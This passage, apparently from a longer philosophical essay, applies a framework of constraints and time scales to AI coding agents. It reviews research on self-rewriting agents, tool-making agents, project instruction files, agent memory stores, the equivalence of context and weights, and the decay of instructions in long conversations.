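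Their experiment used a security audit with one hidden flaw that let users bypass a login. An agent with a single long prompt converted six files into readable code and missed the flaw. A second agent, whose steps the researchers organised with the software library LangGraph, converted none. A third added checks between stages but relied on the agent's own report of what it had finished within a stage. It converted 25,232 files, analysed 19 of them and also missed the flaw. StateGate's agents converted 178 files, analysed them all and found the flaw.

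This evidence is promising but limited, since it comes from a single task with one set of figures per method. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested the parts of StateGate separately, so the improvement could come from the checks, the separate agents or the shorter prompts. They also acknowledge that a check can make an agent open a file but can't ensure that the model understands it.

### An agent that writes its successor

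*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues' system evaluates changes with tests instead of proofs.

The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, it selects a parent, and a separate model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one improvement. The parent then writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent still works and can still edit code.

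The chance of selecting a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weaker agents therefore get a turn too, and some of them lead to better ones later.

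Over 80 iterations, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent wrote all the new versions, the SWE-bench score reached only 39.0%, and without the archive, only 23.0%. The agents' changes included an editing tool that could replace part of a file instead of all of it, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

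The model weights, the benchmark, and the rules for maintaining the archive and selecting parents stayed fixed, and the agents could not edit them.

The agent code is a constraint on each benchmark task, because a version is complete before its tests begin. It is also a constraint on writing the next version, because the parent remains unchanged in the archive. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, with two iterations at a time, so each new version took roughly eight hours to write and test. This is slow dependence if the tests count as part of production. But the writing alone is a single coding task, and may take no longer than a task that the new version later solves. The parent's code stays constant because the changes go into a new version, however quickly the agent makes them.

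Later systems have scored higher, but often with different models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench problems. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports consistent gains from comparing several agents or tasks before each change, whereas earlier systems based each change on a single failed attempt.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agents edit the procedure for proposing improvements. The results on Polyglot were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The new system scored 71% on test papers when predicting whether conferences had accepted them. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to this task scored 59%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The models and the evaluation remained fixed, as did the selection of parents in the main experiments.

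### Tools made during a run

Live-SWE-agent changes part of its own software while working on a problem. Xia and colleagues start from mini-SWE-agent, which can only run shell commands, and add instructions for writing tools as small scripts. After every step, a message prompts the agent to consider whether a new or revised tool would help. In one case, the agent wrote a script that displays library catalogue records in readable form, because the problem's tests used such records.

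With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the share rose from 74.2% to 77.4%, higher than any other system on the leaderboard at the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the agent solved 45.8% of problems, compared with 43.6% for an agent with about 7,000 lines of human-written code.

On a sample of 50 problems, the agent solved 62% without making tools and 76% with the full method. When Xia and colleagues left out the message after each step, the agent solved only 64%, although it still made 2.9 tools per problem, compared with 3.3 with the full method. The message may help by leading to more suitable tools, or in a way largely unrelated to tools. The method also needs a capable model. GPT-5-Nano's score dropped from 44% to 14% because the model often got stuck in a loop.

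The weights, the loop and the limits on steps and cost stay fixed during a run, so the separation of time scales is as clear for them as in an ordinary agent. The separation is weaker for the tools, because the agent can write a script in one model call and use it for the rest of the run. If it never revises the script, this is fast dependence of the durable kind, as with the plaster cast. If it revises the script, each version constrains only the searches or edits that use it, not the whole run.

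| System | What changes | When | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | agent code, including tools | between tested versions | weights, benchmark, archive rules, method of proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | the same, plus the method of proposing changes | between tested versions | weights, evaluation, usually parent selection |
| Live-SWE-agent | tools | during a run | weights, loop, limits |

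Xia and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually change the loop during a run as well. Gödel Agent, an earlier system, already does something like this. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory while the program runs. The parts it replaces therefore constrain only what happens between patches.

### When unchanged code stops working

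Code can stop working even if nobody edits it. Xia and colleagues mention that older versions of grep, a standard program for searching text, lack an option for skipping folders. If an agent saves a search script that uses this option and someone later moves the project to a machine with an older grep, every search in the unchanged script will end in an error message.

Whether conservation has failed depends on which features are relevant. If the relevant features are the commands in the script, condition II still holds because the commands have not changed. Condition I fails, at least if B is the list of matching lines, because the script no longer helps to produce one. But if the relevant feature is the script's fit with the installed version of grep, that has changed. Bich and Mossio's view that a constraint's power comes from a configuration of parts somewhat supports the second answer,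 because the script and grep only work together.

It is probably more useful not to count fitting its surroundings as a feature of the script. Otherwise the script would "change" whenever someone altered another program it needed, and comparing its contents before and after would no longer show whether it had changed. It is clearer to treat grep as a second constraint on the search and say that the script lost its effect because someone replaced grep. If this happened during a run, the script would be conserved over the run, but the pair of script and grep would not.

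A mismatch can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the paper-review experiment, the first hyperagent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score to this interface failure rather than to a complete lack of ability in the model.

More often, a change elsewhere alters the size of the effect. Zhang and colleagues tested the original agent code and the best code from their SWE-bench run with two other models. The new code raised the score from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini and from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain about four times as large. On Polyglot, the best code raised the score by 16.5 percentage points with the model used in the search, but by little more than one point with either of two other models.

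A file can therefore remain unchanged but no longer be a constraint, so one has to repeat the replacement test when something the code works with changes. Stored code may need rewriting to keep the same effect, even though preserving the file itself takes almost no upkeep. Live-SWE-agent largely avoids this problem because it discards its tools after each task. Xia and colleagues propose saving the useful ones for later tasks, which would require a person or an agent to keep them working.

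## Standing prompts and memory stores

If Live-SWE-agent kept its tools for later tasks, the scripts would be among the files that persist after a run. Most of these files are ordinary text, such as system prompts, project instruction files and agents' notes to themselves. Almost anyone on a project can edit its instruction file, as can the agent, whereas few people can change a model's weights.

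### Reading and writing

For a system prompt, let A be the project and the context just after the programmer's request, let B be the finished work, and let τ be perhaps half an hour. The run does not change the system prompt, so condition II holds. Condition I is less certain. Anthropic in effect performed a removal test when it cut most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and measured no loss on coding evaluations. If B is the score on those evaluations, the deleted lines were not constraints on it, at least for those models.

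Whether a project instruction file is a constraint also depends on B. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports tests on three Python projects, using files that were mostly style guides and architecture notes. The files did not measurably improve the correctness of the agents' code, although the tests could only rule out gains larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite. Such a file may therefore constrain which commands the agent runs, even if it does not constrain whether the code works.

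In a searchable memory database, the candidate is usually a single entry. Suppose the database holds 500 entries and a search returns three. The text of those three can affect the run. The other 497 don't affect it, except that a change to one of them might have pushed another entry out of the results. Some databases also record when an agent last read an entry, so reading changes the stored record. Condition II still holds, because the model receives only the entry's text, which reading doesn't change.

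Writing reverses the roles. When someone edits an instruction file, A is the old text and B is the new text. The constraints are whatever shapes the edit, such as a text editor or, if an agent makes it, the weights and the agent code.

### One file in both roles

A single run can include both processes. Suppose a run starts at 10:00 with the Redis note in its context, and the note now includes the port number that programs use to reach Redis. At 10:20 the tests fail to connect. The agent finds that someone has moved Redis to another port, and it corrects the note. At 11:00 the agent code compacts the context, and the agent reads the note again before continuing. The run ends at noon.

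The old note constrains the first 20 minutes of work. At 10:20, an edit that takes a few seconds produces the corrected note, which constrains the rest of the run from 11:00. The port number changes during the two hours, so it is not a constraint on the whole run. The statement that the tests need Redis is the same at noon as at 10:00, so it can constrain the whole run.

Between 10:20 and 11:00, the context contains both the old line and the correction, because editing a file on disk does not change the copy that Claude Code loaded into the context at the start. A stored text therefore affects a run only when the agent code or the agent reads it, and after that its effect depends on what happens to the copy.

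### How often people edit instruction files

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories. Depending on the coding agent, 59% to 67% of the files had more than one commit. The median time between commits to a file was 23.8 hours for Claude Code, 22.3 hours for OpenAI's Codex and 68.0 hours for GitHub Copilot.

If edits came exactly 23.8 hours apart, a one-hour run starting at a random moment would have about a 4% chance of including one. The true chance is probably lower, because edits come in bursts and most time falls in the long gaps between bursts. An instruction file that people maintain therefore usually stays constant during a run, though less reliably than frozen weights do.

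Most edits make the files longer. Claude Code files had a median length of 485 words, and the median commit to one added 57 words. The median number of words deleted was below 15 for all three agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 of the commits and found that 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and fewer than 20 deleted any. They conclude that people extend the files as new requirements come up, and seldom edit them in quick succession to debug a prompt.

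### Why the files keep growing

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, drew on the same list of repositories but tracked individual instructions. A program split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes in 1,867 repositories. Excluding wholesale rewrites, the files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit. The average increase since a file's first version peaked at 226%.

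That average is somewhat misleading. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files that grew far more must account for much of the increase. The number of instructions rose in 64.3% of repositories with several versions and fell in 26.6%.

People usually remove instructions in bulk. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% went in a commit that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after such a rewrite. The rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%, and growth then resumed at 4.8% per commit, up from 2.8%.

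Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there. Two instructions may cover the same requirement, so that deleting either one does no harm but deleting both does. To be sure which instructions are unnecessary, someone would have to test every combination. The median file ended with 39 instructions, which have 2^39, or about 550 billion, combinations. Someone who remembers the reason for an instruction can skip all of this. (The same difficulty affects the removal test for constraints in general, because removing one of two redundant constraints makes no visible difference.)

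In the model, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at a given commit is

h(a) = s · e^(−ba)

where a is the instruction's age in commits, s is the chance that it is unnecessary, and e^(−ba) is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason for it. The best fit to the data has s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. The chance of recovering the reason therefore halves every ln 2/0.222 = 3.1 commits, or roughly every three days if commits come a day apart. The share of instructions that nobody ever deletes individually is

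(1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · (1 − h(3)) · … ≈ 0.745

The product stays well above zero because h falls quickly. About three quarters of instructions remain until someone rewrites the file, and the file grows in proportion to the number of commits. If the chance of deletion instead stayed at 3% per commit, an instruction would last 33 commits on average, and a file that gained six instructions per commit would level off at about 200.

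The data are correlational, but they fit this model better than the alternatives that Chakrabarti tested. The chance that an instruction is deleted falls with its age, whereas it should rise if instructions became outdated. The number of deletions increases with the size of the file, which should not happen if people had a fixed amount of effort for pruning. People also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if they are more likely to remember the reasons for their own.

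Chakrabarti's experiments used tasks with hidden requirements that could be checked automatically, such as a set number of sentences. A model had to work out the requirements by adding and deleting instructions in a prompt, guided only by vague complaints such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". Each round used a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier rounds. In one version, the model could attach a comment to each instruction explaining why it was there. The copies that edited the prompt in later rounds saw these comments, but the model carrying out the task did not.

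After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the originals, while prompts with comments had 1.4% more. Both kinds met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, whereas the original instructions met 85.6%. The comments therefore kept the prompts small but didn't help the model find what was missing. Small size alone is also a poor measure of prompt quality, because in a shorter experiment, maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks kept their prompts just as small, but those prompts met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements.

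Chakrabarti also had a model prune instruction files from 11 real repositories. Agents followed 42.1% of the applicable instructions before pruning, 44.2% after the model pruned with comments, and 37.6% after it pruned without them, so much of the comments' benefit came from avoiding bad deletions. The test covered a single pruning step, and other models judged the results.

A comment of this kind is a constraint on editing the file, because it affects which instructions the maintainer deletes and isn't changed by being read. It is not a constraint on the runs, because the agent carrying out the task never receives it. Comments may be especially useful for notes that agents write, because an agent starts each run with a fresh context and has usually lost the reasons for its notes by the next day.

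### How an agent writes its own memory

Miteski (2026), in *Memory as Metabolism*, proposes a store of linked entries, called a wiki, that an agent maintains for one person over several years. It is a detailed design, but Miteski presents no results from an implementation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built and tested a system called ACE, in which an agent collects advice for itself in a "playbook". (They are a different team from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

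Both designs begin by capturing information. In Miteski's design, new material goes into a raw buffer. A simple filter rejects obvious garbage and duplicates and adds a timestamp, but does not check whether the material is correct. In ACE, the system records the model's steps as it attempts a task. The model also marks which playbook entries helped and which were misleading.

The next step is selection. In ACE, the same model reads the record in a second call and extracts lessons, with up to five rounds of refinement. Miteski postpones selection until a scheduled session, when the agent compares the entries in the buffer with one another before comparing them with the wiki. Three new entries that agree can then outweigh an old entry that contradicts them, whereas the agent might reject each one if they arrived separately. Miteski acknowledges that all three can still be wrong.

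Consolidation adds what the agent has selected to the existing store. In ACE, the model writes a few short entries, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook without changing the other entries. Zhang and colleagues show the risk of rewriting everything with an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrote all of its advice at every step. At step 60 the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model cut it to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any advice.

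Retrieval brings stored text back into a run. ACE places its playbook in the context, which is practical partly because the playbook doesn't change during use, so a server can reuse its KV cache. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from a cache. For larger stores, Miteski recommends keeping entries as plain text with a separate index for searching by meaning.

The last step is deletion, which ACE mostly limits to near-duplicates. Miteski gives each entry a vitality score:

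vitality = w₁/(days since last read) + w₂ · (number of reads) + w₃ · usefulness + w₄ · gravity − w₅ · distortion

The weights w₁ to w₅ set the importance of each term. Gravity measures how much of the wiki depends on the entry, and distortion measures how much repeated summarising has damaged it. The agent replaces low-scoring entries with summaries and archives the originals. Entries with high gravity are exempt, however long ago the agent last read them.

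About once a month at most, the agent also audits the entries with the highest gravity. It suspends one, repeats queries that used it, and restores it if the answers get worse. If the answers stay the same, the entry loses some of its protection, and if they improve, the agent archives it. This is a removal test for condition I, and it has the weakness Chakrabarti describes. If two entries contain the same important fact, suspending either one alone doesn't change the answers, so both could lose their protection.

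The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes current systems as alternating between keeping too much and compressing so much that they lose rare but vital facts. It suggests a probation period, after which a note enters long-term storage only if it passes checks.

ACE's playbook raised the average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks involving email, files and other common applications, from 42.4% to 59.4%. The system still reached 57.2% without access to correct answers while writing the playbook, because it could observe whether its code had worked. On one financial task with no such feedback, the score fell from 70.7% to 67.3% as the agent updated its playbook. A note can satisfy condition I even if it misleads the agent and makes its results worse.

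### Writing during a run and between runs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why many designs separate capture from consolidation. Capture has to be quick because the agent's next action waits for it. Good consolidation needs model calls that use a lot of compute, so a background program can do it while the agent is idle. Dorovatas and colleagues propose a similar division for memory that eventually moves into the model's weights.

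| Text | Changes during a run | Changes between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | few, if people do the editing | often about a day apart |
| Claude Code's notes | the agent can add or edit notes | another run can edit them |
| Playbook in ACE | none | after each task, or only during a preparation phase |
| Wiki in Miteski's design | new entries go only to the buffer | nightly or weekly consolidation |

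ACE has two modes. In the offline mode, the system writes the playbook from training tasks and then leaves it fixed. In the online mode, the agent completes a task with the current playbook, then updates the playbook before the next task. The playbook is a constraint on each task in both modes, but over a series of 100 tasks in the online mode, it is part of what changes.

Miteski's design is less clear on this point. Miteski writes that the wiki changes only in scheduled sessions, but also that decay, which can reduce an entry to a summary, runs continuously. If an entry were reduced during a run, its text would not be conserved. The design could avoid this by updating the scores continuously and postponing the summaries.

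*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) presents a system in which reading has a delayed effect. After every k sessions, a trained model collects the new entries and any older entries that the agent has retrieved since the last consolidation. If B is the whole store, R is this collection and S is the set of replacements the model writes, the new store is

B_new = (B \ R) ∪ S

Everything outside R stays the same. Retrieving an entry marks it for replacement but does not change it during the run, so the entry can be a constraint on that run. In Miteski's design, the entries the agent seldom reads are the most likely to change, while in Auto-Dreamer an old entry stays the same until the agent reads it.

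### Quick to write, slow to disappear

The Redis note took perhaps two minutes to produce, including the failed test that revealed the problem. If it then guides a run that needs half an hour to finish a feature, this is fast dependence, because producing the note took less time than the process it guides.

Each run that uses the note is a separate process with its own τ, so keeping the note in use for weeks does not by itself make τ weeks long. A bacterium's digestion likewise has a short τ even if it continues all day. For τ to be three weeks, B must take three weeks to produce, as when a large project is moved to a new database. If a note written in two minutes guides the whole move, it acts on a process about 15,000 times as long as the one that produced it.

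Agent-written memory can also be a case of slow dependence. Building ACE's playbook for AppWorld offline took 9,517 seconds (just over two and a half hours) and included 357 task attempts. If the attempts ran one after another, each took less than half a minute on average. The dependence is slow because the playbook takes hours to build and then guides tasks of that length. The Redis note is also a case of slow dependence if the process is a single model call that lasts a few seconds.

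Where the dependence is fast, the note is more like the plaster cast than the enzyme that hardens bone, because people maintain the disk it is stored on. If the agent stopped running for a month, the note would still be there.

The same formula nevertheless applies to the enzyme and the instruction file. If items are added at a steady rate, their number levels off at that rate multiplied by their average lifetime, which is how the enzyme reached its steady 10,000 molecules. In Chakrabarti's model, most instructions last until someone rewrites the file, so their average lifetime has no limit and the total never levels off. Enzymes disappear unless the cell works to keep them, whereas instructions stay in the file with almost no effort and it is hard to remove the right ones.

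A false note in a memory store lasts as long as a true one unless somebody corrects it, whereas a cell soon loses a faulty enzyme molecule and will probably replace it with a sound one. Miteski acknowledges that a false entry can gain extra protection once many other entries depend on it.

Miteski's vitality score makes entries somewhat more like enzymes, because continued use helps to preserve them, and an entry that agents stop reading will eventually shrink to a summary. But entries decay only because their designers decided they should, under a rule that people chose. The archive also keeps the full text, and entries with high gravity are exempt from decay.

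### A store that several agents share

Agents that share a store may rely on the same text over very different lengths of time. Suppose one agent spends an afternoon reorganising the billing code and keeps revising a note that describes the new layout, while other agents fix small bugs in five-minute runs. The note is the first agent's current output, but it stays fixed during any five-minute run that falls between two revisions, so it can be a constraint on that run. The amoeba's membrane had two roles at once in the same way.

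The reverse arrangement causes more trouble. Suppose the agent on the billing code works for six hours and repeatedly consults a shared note on how to run the tests. If the short runs follow one another without a break, 72 fit into six hours. If one in ten changes the note, it will change about seven times during the long run, even though it may stay constant while each short run reads it.

The long run did not cause these changes, so the note might still qualify under the looser 2013 wording of condition II. The stricter reading excludes it and is more useful here, because an agent that follows one version of the test instructions in the morning and another in the afternoon is not working under a single constraint, whoever made the edits.

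In Claude Code, a project's instruction file is less exposed to this problem than the agents' shared notes. If CLAUDE.md is part of the repository, each agent that works in a separate copy of the code also has its own copy of the file, while the notes for all the copies are in one directory. Subagents can also keep their own memories, which protects them from one another's edits but means that one subagent may not benefit from what another has learned.

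Whether a shared store is a stable constraint also depends on how agents update it. If they change single entries, as in ACE, an edit to the billing note doesn't change the Redis note, so the constraint is stable for an agent that needs only the Redis note. If each agent rewrites the whole file, any edit could alter everything the others rely on. A system could also save every version and let each run read only the version that was current when it started. The text would then stay constant for six hours, but the agent on the billing code would not see a correction to the test instructions until its next run.

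## The context that a run builds as it goes

The context grows with every token the model writes, whereas an agent's notes on disk stay the same until something edits them. The context is the hardest part of an agent system to classify, because each token the model produces also helps determine the text that follows.

### How a model produces a token

The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer typically has two steps. The first, attention, updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The second, the feed-forward step, transforms each vector separately.

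For attention, the layer computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including i. The better the match with token j, the larger the share of token j's value that goes into the result:

share of j = e^(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ e^(q_i·k_m/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in the key vector, and the sum runs over all tokens m from the first to token i. The shares add up to 1, so one token's share can grow only if others shrink. A layer usually does this several times in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

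After the last layer, the model turns the vector of the final token into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the procedure.

Because the sum stops at token i, no token takes in information from later ones, in any layer. A token's keys and values therefore stay the same as the text grows, so the software can compute them once and keep them in the KV cache. Each new token only adds its own keys and values to the cache. If the agent code changed a word in the middle of the context, the software would have to recompute the keys and values from that word onwards, which is one reason programs like Codex normally add new text only at the end.

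### One transcript at three time scales

In the first run of the coding example, the context starts with 15,000 tokens of system prompt, tool descriptions, project file, notes and the programmer's request (all sizes here are invented). The model writes a 15-token call for `npm test`, and the agent code adds a 400-token report of three failures. The later calls, file contents, edit and final reply add about 3,400 more tokens.

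At the smallest scale, the process is writing one token. To test whether the earlier text constrains this process, let A be the empty place at the end of the context and B the token that fills it. A different test report would change the probabilities for that token, so condition I holds. Writing the token doesn't change the earlier text or its keys and values, so condition II also holds.

For a tool call, B is the call and its result. The text before the call is conserved, and the call and its result are new. Within the call, each token also constrains the ones after it. For example, a model that has just written "npm" is very likely to write "test" next.

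Over the whole run, the 3,800 tokens it added are a product, because they were not there at the start. Only the opening text stays the same from beginning to end.

| Process | Typical time | Conserved | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 20 milliseconds | all the text so far | the new token |
| One tool call and its result | 5 seconds | the text before the call | the call and the result |
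| The whole run | a few minutes | the opening text | everything the run added |

The report of the three failures took five seconds to produce and then guided several minutes of work. Like the plaster cast, it formed quickly relative to the rest of the run and had a lasting effect.

A token takes 20 milliseconds to write, and it then constrains the writing of the next token, which also takes 20 milliseconds. Equal time scales are awkward when another process is still making the constraint, but here the first token is finished before work on the second begins. The tokens form a chain in which a later token never helps to produce or maintain an earlier one, so the tokens of one context cannot be a closed set on their own.

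### How context can act like a change of weights

The context affects the next token so much like the weights do that, on paper, one can exchange one for the other. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, whose first operation is to multiply its input by a matrix of weights W. For the current token x, let A(C, x) be the output of attention with the context C, and A(x) the output without it. They prove that the network gives the same result without the context if one adds the following to W:

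ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The proof is to multiply ΔW by A(x). This gives W(A(C, x) − A(x)), so (W + ΔW)A(x) equals W·A(C, x), which is what the network would have computed with the context.

The weight change equivalent to the context is different for each token, as an example with single numbers in place of matrices shows. Suppose W is 2, A(x) is 3 and A(C, x) is 5. With the context, the network computes 2 × 5 = 10. Without it, a weight of 2 would give only 6, but a weight of 10/3 would give 10, so the context has the effect of raising the weight by 4/3. If A(x) is 4 for the next token and A(C, x) is again 5, the weight would have to be 10/4, an increase of only 1/2.

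The theorem holds whatever the prompt contains and however attention works inside, provided that A(x) is not zero and the layer's output is then multiplied by weights. Real models also carry each vector past the feed-forward network and add it back afterwards, and accounting for this requires changing a second set of numbers. The formula gives the smallest change to W that works, but many others would work equally well.

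Dherin and colleagues checked the result on small models trained for linear regression, or fitting a straight-line relationship to examples. In a ten-layer model, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs that current language models use. They tested it on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion weights. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The altered model without the prompt gave almost the same probabilities as the original model with it, as long as they recomputed the weight change for every new token.

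Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because no computer carries it out when a model reads a prompt. Unlike in test-time training, the stored weights stay the same, so the theorem gives no reason to think they change during a run.

They also show that, as the context grows token by token, the successive changes have the form of gradient descent, the usual method of training. They acknowledge that any series of added changes can be written this way, so the form alone proves little. Their regression experiments are more informative, because the implicit changes reduced the error in much the same way as real training on the same examples.

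The theorem gives good support to condition I for the context, since it shows that text in the context can affect a token in the same way that different weights would. It gives little support to condition II, because the implicit change lasts for only one token and so cannot be what stays the same over a run. Dherin and colleagues looked for a fixed substitute by fitting one change to up to 100 sample tokens. This change approximated the context's effect on new tokens fairly well, but they tried it only on a one-layer regression model. For now, the only lasting candidates are the text and its keys and values.

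### When instructions lose their influence

An instruction can remain in the context word for word and still have less effect as the conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured this in 4,416 trials with 12 models from eight providers. (The "constraints" in the title are instructions.)

In each trial, the model helped investigate a fictional fault in a web application. At the second turn, it read a policy file with eight instructions about style. Three required every response to include a status label at the start, an audit mark at the end, and the incident number. Five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person, and the word "however". Routine requests followed until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the model had to write a full report on the incident. A program checked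 the report against all eight instructions.

With Mistral Large 3, the share of reports without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while every report had the incident number. Gamage recorded results for each separate instruction in four of the models:

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 → turn 25 | Incident number, turn 5 → turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% |
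| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Each percentage comes from only about 30 trials, so a single figure could easily be off by 15 points. The title also overstates the results. Most of the decline was in compliance with the instruction never to use bullet points. Mistral also used code blocks more often as the conversation went on, but the other three models still followed the remaining four "never" instructions at least 93% of the time at turn 25. Qwen also did badly from the start on one instruction to include something, the audit mark, which never appeared in more than half of its reports.

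Gamage favours attention dilution as the explanation, meaning that the instruction's share of attention shrinks as the context grows. The formula for the shares shows how this could work. Suppose that an instruction is 10 tokens long and that each of these tokens counts 20 times as much in the sum as an ordinary one. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the instruction gets 200/(200 + 990), or about 17% of the attention. In a context of 10,000 tokens, it gets 200/(200 + 9,990), or about 2%, even though its words and their keys and values haven't changed.

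But Gamage did not measure attention, because commercial services do not reveal it, and one experiment does not fit the simplest version of this explanation well. Some trials added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, roughly 10,000 tokens in all, while others added descriptions of monitoring tools that were at least as long but had nothing to do with running cloud services. If only length mattered, both should have done similar harm. In the two models that received both, the monitoring text produced only 38% of the cloud text's effect in one and none in the other. Dilution could still be right if cloud tools draw more attention in a conversation about a broken web application, but then the amount of text would not be the main cause.

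The rival explanation is that models imitate their own earlier responses. Every response with an incident number is an example for the next one, whereas a response without bullet points doesn't visibly demonstrate the rule against them. A response that breaks the rule may also encourage the model to break it again. Gamage objects that compliance with the "include" instructions should then have been high from turn 5, which it was not in Nemotron. But imitation needs a few turns to build up, so Nemotron's rise from 37% to 100% seems to me roughly what imitation would produce. Gamage suggests a good way to decide between the two explanations, which is to rewrite a model's earlier responses so that they follow every instruction and then test the model late in the conversation.

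A smaller experiment found no loss at all. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, had collected accounts from people who built software with AI assistants, some of whom reported that the assistant dropped a requirement when it regenerated a file. In Sato's Study 2, ten conversations each with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 followed the same four turns:

1. The model wrote a small shopping-cart program.
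2. It received the instruction to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents.
3. It received an unrelated request, to add a function that lists the three most expensive items.
4. It had to show the complete program.

Fifteen of the 20 conversations could be judged, and the final program followed the instruction in all 15. In seven of them, the model had rewritten the entire program at the third turn. In ten more conversations, an explicit request to reorganise the code replaced the unrelated request, and the final program also followed the instruction in all eight that could be judged.

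With so few trials, the true rate of loss could still be considerable. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no losses in 15 independent trials is (1 − p)^15, which falls to 5% when p is about 18%. For the eight trials, the chance falls to 5% when p is about 31%.

The two results do not conflict, because Sato tested the instruction only two turns after giving it. The instruction was also easier to follow in Sato's test, because by the end of the second turn the context held a program that stored money in whole cents, and the model could copy that code at the fourth turn. In Gamage's trials, nothing comparable reminded the model to avoid bullet points. Sato's experiment therefore shows that rewriting a short program is not enough to make the model lose a requirement, but it does not show that the instruction itself kept its influence.

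### Whether the instruction changed

If an instruction keeps its wording but loses its influence, it is not obvious whether the features that matter for condition II have stayed the same.

One can say that the instruction is conserved but that other text outweighs it. Its words, keys and values are the same at turn 25 as at turn 2, but new text now constrains the same tokens that the instruction does. Similarly, a cell may make more and more of an enzyme that competes with another for the same sugar, and the other enzyme then handles less of the sugar without having changed.

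Alternatively, one can say that the relevant feature is what the instruction contributes to the calculation, rather than its wording. It contributes its value vectors multiplied by their shares, and the shares have shrunk. Bich and Mossio's view that a constraint's power comes from a configuration of parts supports this interpretation, since an instruction at the end of a short context is in a different configuration from one buried in a long one. The first interpretation may also make condition II too easy to meet. Reading never alters a text, so almost any text in a context would pass.

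I think the first reading is better, mainly because a share of attention is a poor candidate for what has to be conserved. The model computes it afresh for each token, from that token's query and all the keys before it. The share can rise or fall sharply between two neighbouring words, so if it had to be conserved, no text would be a constraint even on a short sentence. The share is also almost the effect itself, and if condition II required the effect to stay constant, it would no longer be a separate requirement from condition I.

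On the first reading, though, an instruction that is conserved for a whole run may be a constraint on only part of it, like the unchanged search script that stopped working when someone replaced grep. One therefore has to repeat the replacement test at the point in the run that matters. Gamage's figures do not quite provide such a test, because every trial included the policy file. At turn 25, 20% of Mistral's reports have no bullet points. The instruction may still be having some effect, or the model might have produced the same 20% without it.

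### When a summary replaces the context

In a long run, the context grows until the agent code eventually has to compact it. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes, the agent pauses while a model writes a summary, then resumes from it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agents compact when the window is 90% to 95% full. Others compact at fixed intervals, which often interrupts a subtask and erases information the model still needs, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026).

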